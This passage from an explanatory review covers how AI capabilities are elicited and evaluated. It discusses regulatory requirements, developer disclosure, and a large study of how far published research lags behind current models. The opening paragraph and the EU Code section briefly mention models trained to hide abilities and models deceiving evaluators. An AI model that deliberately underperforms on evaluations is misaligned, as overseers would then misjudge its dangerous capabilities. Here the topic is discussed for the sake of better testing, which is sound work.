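GPT-3's arithmetic is a natural case, and it differs considerably from the password experiments because nobody had trained the model to hide anything. The model needed space to write out its working, which fine-tuning on one direct answer would not have provided. Password experiments are good for finding methods that fail, since a method that can't recover an ability the researchers put there deserves little trust. But success on them doesn't show that a method will work on natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues chose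 artificial cases because researchers know of only a few natural ones, so nobody can yet say how well the two correspond.

### What the rules ask for and what developers disclose

The most demanding official text on elicitation is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later.

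The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Developers who sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Such methods include adjusting inference compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

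The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Developers must carry out a full risk assessment before release, but the chapter also lets them run "lighter-touch" tests during a model's life that don't have to meet the standards in its appendix. A low score on one of these lighter tests should therefore be less reassuring than a low score on a full evaluation might be.

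The Code also says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest lets evaluators only query the model, the middle one adds limited access to its internal workings, and the highest includes fine-tuning. Only the highest would let an evaluator use the method that worked best on the models with hidden abilities.

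American guidance is advisory. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST asked for comments on the draft by the end of March and described its practices as preliminary in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation", according to NAAIMES, whose own guidance builds on the draft. NAAIMES asks for elicitation at a level relevant to the test's purpose, which isn't always the highest possible.

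Developers disclose some of their methods in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and pass@5 results in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These details help, but readers need more of them to judge a low score. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* asks for information on fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts, and says companies should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or refused to show it.

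Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to go beyond disclosure and require developers to state that their elicitation was adequate and defend this claim to outside experts. Development would stop if the defence failed. This would rightly put the burden of proof on developers, but it could also stop nearly all advanced development, because Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the claim for harm that an AI system might cause on its own.

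### Matching the method to the claim

How much elicitation an evaluation should use depends on the claim it is meant to support. A score that took specialists three weeks of tuning is of little use to a company choosing a customer service model. To estimate what a skilled attacker could do, though, a safety test has to go beyond ordinary settings. The table shows what evaluators need for some common claims.

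| Claim | Suitable conditions | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Any recorded method, with more than one success | How often it succeeds in normal use |
| Model A beats model B under these conditions | The same prompts, tools and budget for both | Whether other conditions would reverse the order |
| Model A's best beats model B's best | Equal effort to tune each model | Whether the effort was really equal |
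| Customers will usually get a good answer | The product's normal settings and typical requests | What a determined user could achieve |
| A beginner could not misuse the model | Prompts from real beginners, with the model's safeguards as released | What happens when beginners copy better methods |
| Nobody could misuse the model | The strongest available methods, including fine-tuning, with safeguards off | Methods that nobody has found yet |

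AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists how much effort to spend on each model as a key question when evaluators have little time. Spending equal time on each model doesn't necessarily give them an equal chance, because a team that has tested one company's models for years already knows which prompts suit them, but has to work this out for a company whose models it hasn't tested before. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reporting one score with standard settings and another after tuning, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

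When a test is meant to represent inexperienced attackers, AISI suggests taking the prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced people. The result may soon be out of date, because one skilled user can publish a method that thousands of beginners then copy.

Limited resources constrain all of these choices. AISI's pilot approach in 2024 started with automated tests that take a few days, and moved on to manual elicitation and expert testing, which can take several weeks, if the early results were surprising or worrying. This saves effort on models that are plainly weak, but it depends on the automated tests to reveal signs of a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts with basic prompts, there is about an 82% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and the evaluators would then never begin the tests that might raise that rate. AISI lists such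 missed cases as an open problem. Evaluators could estimate how often they occur by also running the manual and expert tests on a few models whose automated results raised no concern.

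## How far published research lags behind current models and methods

Many research papers test AI models that are already well behind the best ones available, and few describe their settings fully. Readers still often take the results to describe current AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the ones its readers will assume it tested. This gap adds to the time new methods take to reach researchers, such as the 18 months before anyone carefully tested step-by-step prompting.

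### Measuring the gap in 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor released a first version of their study in May 2026 and a revised one, with different figures, in September. For the September version, they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers published since January 2022 that mentioned terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. The 18,574 papers that qualified tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and reported a numerical result.

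DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to determine whether it qualified and to record which models the researchers had tested and what they concluded. For the 4,766 papers with full text available, it also searched for the test date and settings.

To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. For each paper,

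gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

If researchers tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-5 was the best model available, the gap would be 20 points. Most papers don't state a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where a gap could be calculated. About 17% of these papers had no gap because they included the best model available. Medians ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

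The delay implied by the 10.45-point gap depends on how fast scores rise. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 to 15 points a year, which makes the gap eight or nine months. From March 2023 to April 2026, the best score rose by about 12.5 points a year, which makes it ten months. At the slower rate before April 2024, roughly 8 points a year, it would be about 16 months.

The gap also grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year and the models in papers by about 8.4, or two-thirds as fast. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure equals the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most common model in that year's papers. By 2024 GPT-4 was the most common model, and the best models were probably only slightly ahead of it on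 the assumed test dates. Many researchers then kept using GPT-4 after better models came out. It was still the second most common model in papers from early 2026, after GPT-4o.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues, whose work Gringras and Salahshoor review, also found a growing delay in medical research. They measured the time from a model's release to the study's publication, so their result doesn't depend on the ECI or on guessing test dates.

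### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap into three parts:

- **Time:** the researchers tested an older model when a newer one was available.
- **Tier:** they tested a cheaper model when the same developer offered a stronger one of about the same age.
- **Configuration:** they didn't report settings that affect the result, such as whether reasoning was on.

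The estimated effect of choosing a cheaper model comes from 4,014 papers for which the developer had released a stronger model within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. This can't show how often researchers choose cheaper models, because the analysis includes only papers in which they did. The median also depends heavily on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the papers, the tested model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4, with recorded release dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median to 8.54 points.

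Gringras and Salahshoor recorded only whether papers reported their settings, so the effect of configuration cannot be given in points. Among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was on or off. Abstracts are short, so full texts are a fairer test, but only 21.2% of full texts stated it. Only 18.4% of full texts gave a test date; the share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

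Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them. This figure may exaggerate the problem, since researchers who don't mention tools probably didn't provide them. When a paper doesn't say whether the model used reasoning, that is harder to guess, because some models reason by default and others don't.

Abstracts also tend to generalise. About 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the models tested. This figure corrects for mistakes by DeepSeek, which put about 42% of abstracts in this category. Checks against human coders suggested that it recognised about 75% of the abstracts that belonged there and wrongly included about 5% of the others. If the true share is x, then

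0.75x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.42

which gives x ≈ 53%. The two human coders didn't fully agree about which abstracts belonged in the category. Using one coder's judgements gives 50.2%, and using the other's gives 58.6%.

A general conclusion about AI can be reasonable, because a study of many strong models supports one better than a study of a single weak model does. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't separate these two kinds of study. Even so, a doctor who reads only that "AI" failed at a task can't tell whether the researchers tested the best model available or one released three years earlier.

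### How firm the estimate is

The median gap is almost certain to be above zero, because researchers can't test models better than the best one available. The tiny p-value for this result therefore means very little, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
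| Papers without a test date: testing on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Papers without a test date: testing a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a usable test date | 3.52 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model then available in it | 2.21 |

Papers that state when their tests took place had a gap of 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This figure doesn't rely on guessed test dates, but it may understate the gap across all papers. Researchers who record the date may also take more care in choosing a model. Papers with full texts available were more likely to come from 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 gap was unusually small.

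Moving the test date changes how much of the delay comes from the choice of model and how much from publication, but not how out of date the paper is when it appears. The median gap at publication is about 15 points, or roughly a year of progress, and it keeps growing while people cite the paper.

The assumed date also probably makes journals, with a median gap of 12.63 points, look worse than they are, and arXiv preprints, with a median gap of 2.91, look better. The 180 days roughly match the time from submission to publication in a journal, but researchers run their tests before they submit. They may post a preprint soon after testing.

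The last two rows of the table concern papers that don't say which model "ChatGPT" was. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1,897 papers, which could make the gap too large. The full text of 189 of these papers named a model, and in 119 of them it was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most generous assumption makes the gap too small, since many people used the free version. The true median could easily be several points below 10.45. The growth of the gap is better supported, at between 3.4 and 4.4 points a year under each treatment of "ChatGPT" and between 1.8 and 6.0 for each assumed test date.

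Machine classification adds further uncertainty. When DeepSeek classified the same abstracts twice, its judgements about general conclusions matched 88.7% of the time. In the human check, two coders working separately named the same main model in only 72% of papers. The researchers had promised to stop and revise their method if agreement fell this low, but a different calculation gave a passing score and they continued. They later used a fixed rule that picks the best model in each paper. Picking the model furthest behind instead raises the median gap to 14.01 points, so disagreement over the main model is unlikely to have created the gap.

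Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for one of their main hypotheses, that papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested models that were further behind. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in those papers (95% interval for the difference, −0.79 to 0.20). The study therefore gives no reason to think that discouraging results come mainly from outdated models. A model's age still matters more for negative conclusions, because a better model can overturn a claim that AI can't do a task but will rarely overturn a claim that it can.

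The gap in ECI points also measures only the choice of model. For each benchmark, the index uses the model's best score across different settings. A study of the best model available therefore has a gap of zero even if it was run with reasoning off and a poor prompt. A study that got excellent results from an older model could have a gap of 20. The disclosure figures don't measure the quality of prompts and settings either, because a paper can report a poor prompt in full. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

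### Multiplying the losses

To illustrate how weak choices could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor take Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and lower it in nine steps. Each step multiplies the score by a factor for one change, such as an older model or the loss of tools. The product of the nine factors is about 0.123:

80.8% × 0.123 ≈ 9.9%

The 9.9% figure is calculated from nine factors, not measured by running a model under the final conditions. Only three of the factors come from direct comparisons on this benchmark, and the model also changed in each of those. The researchers estimated the other six from the closest published experiments they could find.

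Multiplying the factors also assumes that the losses don't overlap, and multiplying the gains from different methods has the same problem. If a scaffold helps only by providing tools, removing both the scaffold and the tools lowers performance no more than removing either one. Several modest losses could together make a strong model look very weak, but the calculation doesn't measure how much a typical paper understates a model's ability.

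### What software engineers report and what reviewers want

For *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) read 286 papers published since 2022 at software engineering's three leading conferences. They also asked conference reviewers which details a paper must include, and analysed 89 responses.

| Detail | Papers that include it (%) | Reviewers who call it essential (%) |
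|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92.3 | 97.8 |
| Exact version | 16.4 | 82.0 |
| Exact wording of prompts | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Reasons for the prompt's design | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| Prompting as a possible source of error | 23.4 | 60.7 |

The largest difference is for the exact version. Korn and colleagues didn't count a name such as "GPT-3.5" as a version, because developers update models without changing their names. They suggest that some authors may not know this, or may think the differences between versions are too small to matter. Page limits probably also lead authors to omit details, although an exact version takes only a few characters.

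Only 46.5% of the papers mentioned any attempt to refine the prompt. In the others, readers can't tell whether the researchers used their first prompt or the best of 50, and a low score means something different in each case.

About 15% of the contacted reviewers completed the survey, and those with strong views on prompts may have been more likely to reply. The papers are also somewhat old, since many were probably written by mid-2024. Reporting seems to have improved slightly over the years, but the median paper still included only about half of the 11 practices the researchers checked.

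Papers in leading medical journals report some details more often. In a study that Gringras and Salahshoor also review, Ko and colleagues examined 159 papers in such journals. They found that 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of testing, but only 6.3% stated whether the model could search the web.

### What happened when researchers reran old tests

The best way to find out whether an old conclusion still holds is to repeat the test with a newer model or better elicitation. For example, step-by-step prompting raised models' low scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Retests of *The Illusion of Thinking* overturned its result on River Crossing but not its result on the Tower of Hanoi.

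*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) revisited a benchmark in which models decide which papers belong in a literature review, and found that newer models did only marginally better than older ones. But most of the newer models ran at low reasoning effort, so the study made no serious attempt to get the most out of them. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong too, which would limit any model's score.

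A rerun can also produce different scores because the grader has changed. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated three mental-health benchmarks in which one model grades another's answers. With the original GPT-4o grader, the results were almost the same as before. On another benchmark, the developers had withdrawn the original graders, and newer models from the same families gave the same answers lower scores. A reader who compares old and new scores without checking the grader could think that the tested models had got worse.

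A model's results can change in as little as six weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests how models apply rules with exceptions, reports that several of its own results for leading models didn't repeat over that period with the same prompt and software, although the developers hadn't announced a new version. Some of the change could be random variation, but readers couldn't investigate the cause if a study gave only the model's name.

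Researchers may also lose access to a model before they can check a suspected mistake. Sarkar withdrew his conclusion that models from two companies were inaccessible, because his program's time limit may have cut off their responses. One of the models has since been retired, so he can't check whether that happened.

To learn why a conclusion changed, researchers need to vary the model and the elicitation method separately. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) compares how much each prompting technique adds over a plain prompt in a model and in its successor. Choosing the successor is difficult because a newer model may also differ in size and design. These few reruns aren't a random sample of the literature, so they can't show how often better models or methods would reverse a published conclusion.

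### Checklists and the case for older models

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model, the date and means of access, settings such as reasoning effort and tools, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items:

- the exact model version;
- the kind of model the claim is about, such as the best available or a cheaper one;
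- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that setting.

An author could give all three in two sentences, as in this invented example: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API in March 2026, with low reasoning effort and no tools. Our results describe a low-cost model and may not apply to the strongest models available."

The example includes a date, but the three items don't require one. This is odd because missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in the authors' own study. The checklist's separate specification rejects papers that lack the model version or the test date, and this conflict hasn't yet been resolved. The date seems worth requiring because it takes only a few words and lets readers work out which other models were available.

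*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that researchers report versions and settings, keep session records and include an open model for comparison. Checklists can make a paper easier to interpret, but they don't give researchers access to better models. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also want funders to pay for access, though they haven't tested whether this funding or the checklist would narrow the gap.

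Researchers can reasonably use an older or cheaper model to save money. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) needed more than 3,000 requests to repeat just two parts of an earlier study. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to classify papers with GPT-5.4-mini but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human coders more often than DeepSeek did about which conclusions were general, but DeepSeek did well enough for them to process more than 100,000 records.

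An older model may also be the right one to study. Researchers who want to know what answers patients get from a free chatbot need to test that chatbot, even if a paid model gives better answers. Researchers repeating an earlier experiment need the original model, which its developer may withdraw. The team repeating the code-repair study had to finish its runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's retirement date. Models with published weights are safer for repeat experiments if researchers keep their own copy. A commercial service may withdraw such models, as happened to Sarkar.

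Researchers can use older models without misleading anyone if they limit their claims. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on data-science tasks between March and June 2025. It gives those dates, notes that newer models have replaced all four, and doesn't claim that the newer ones are equally inconsistent. It does argue that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging any model, and it provides a procedure for testing current ones.
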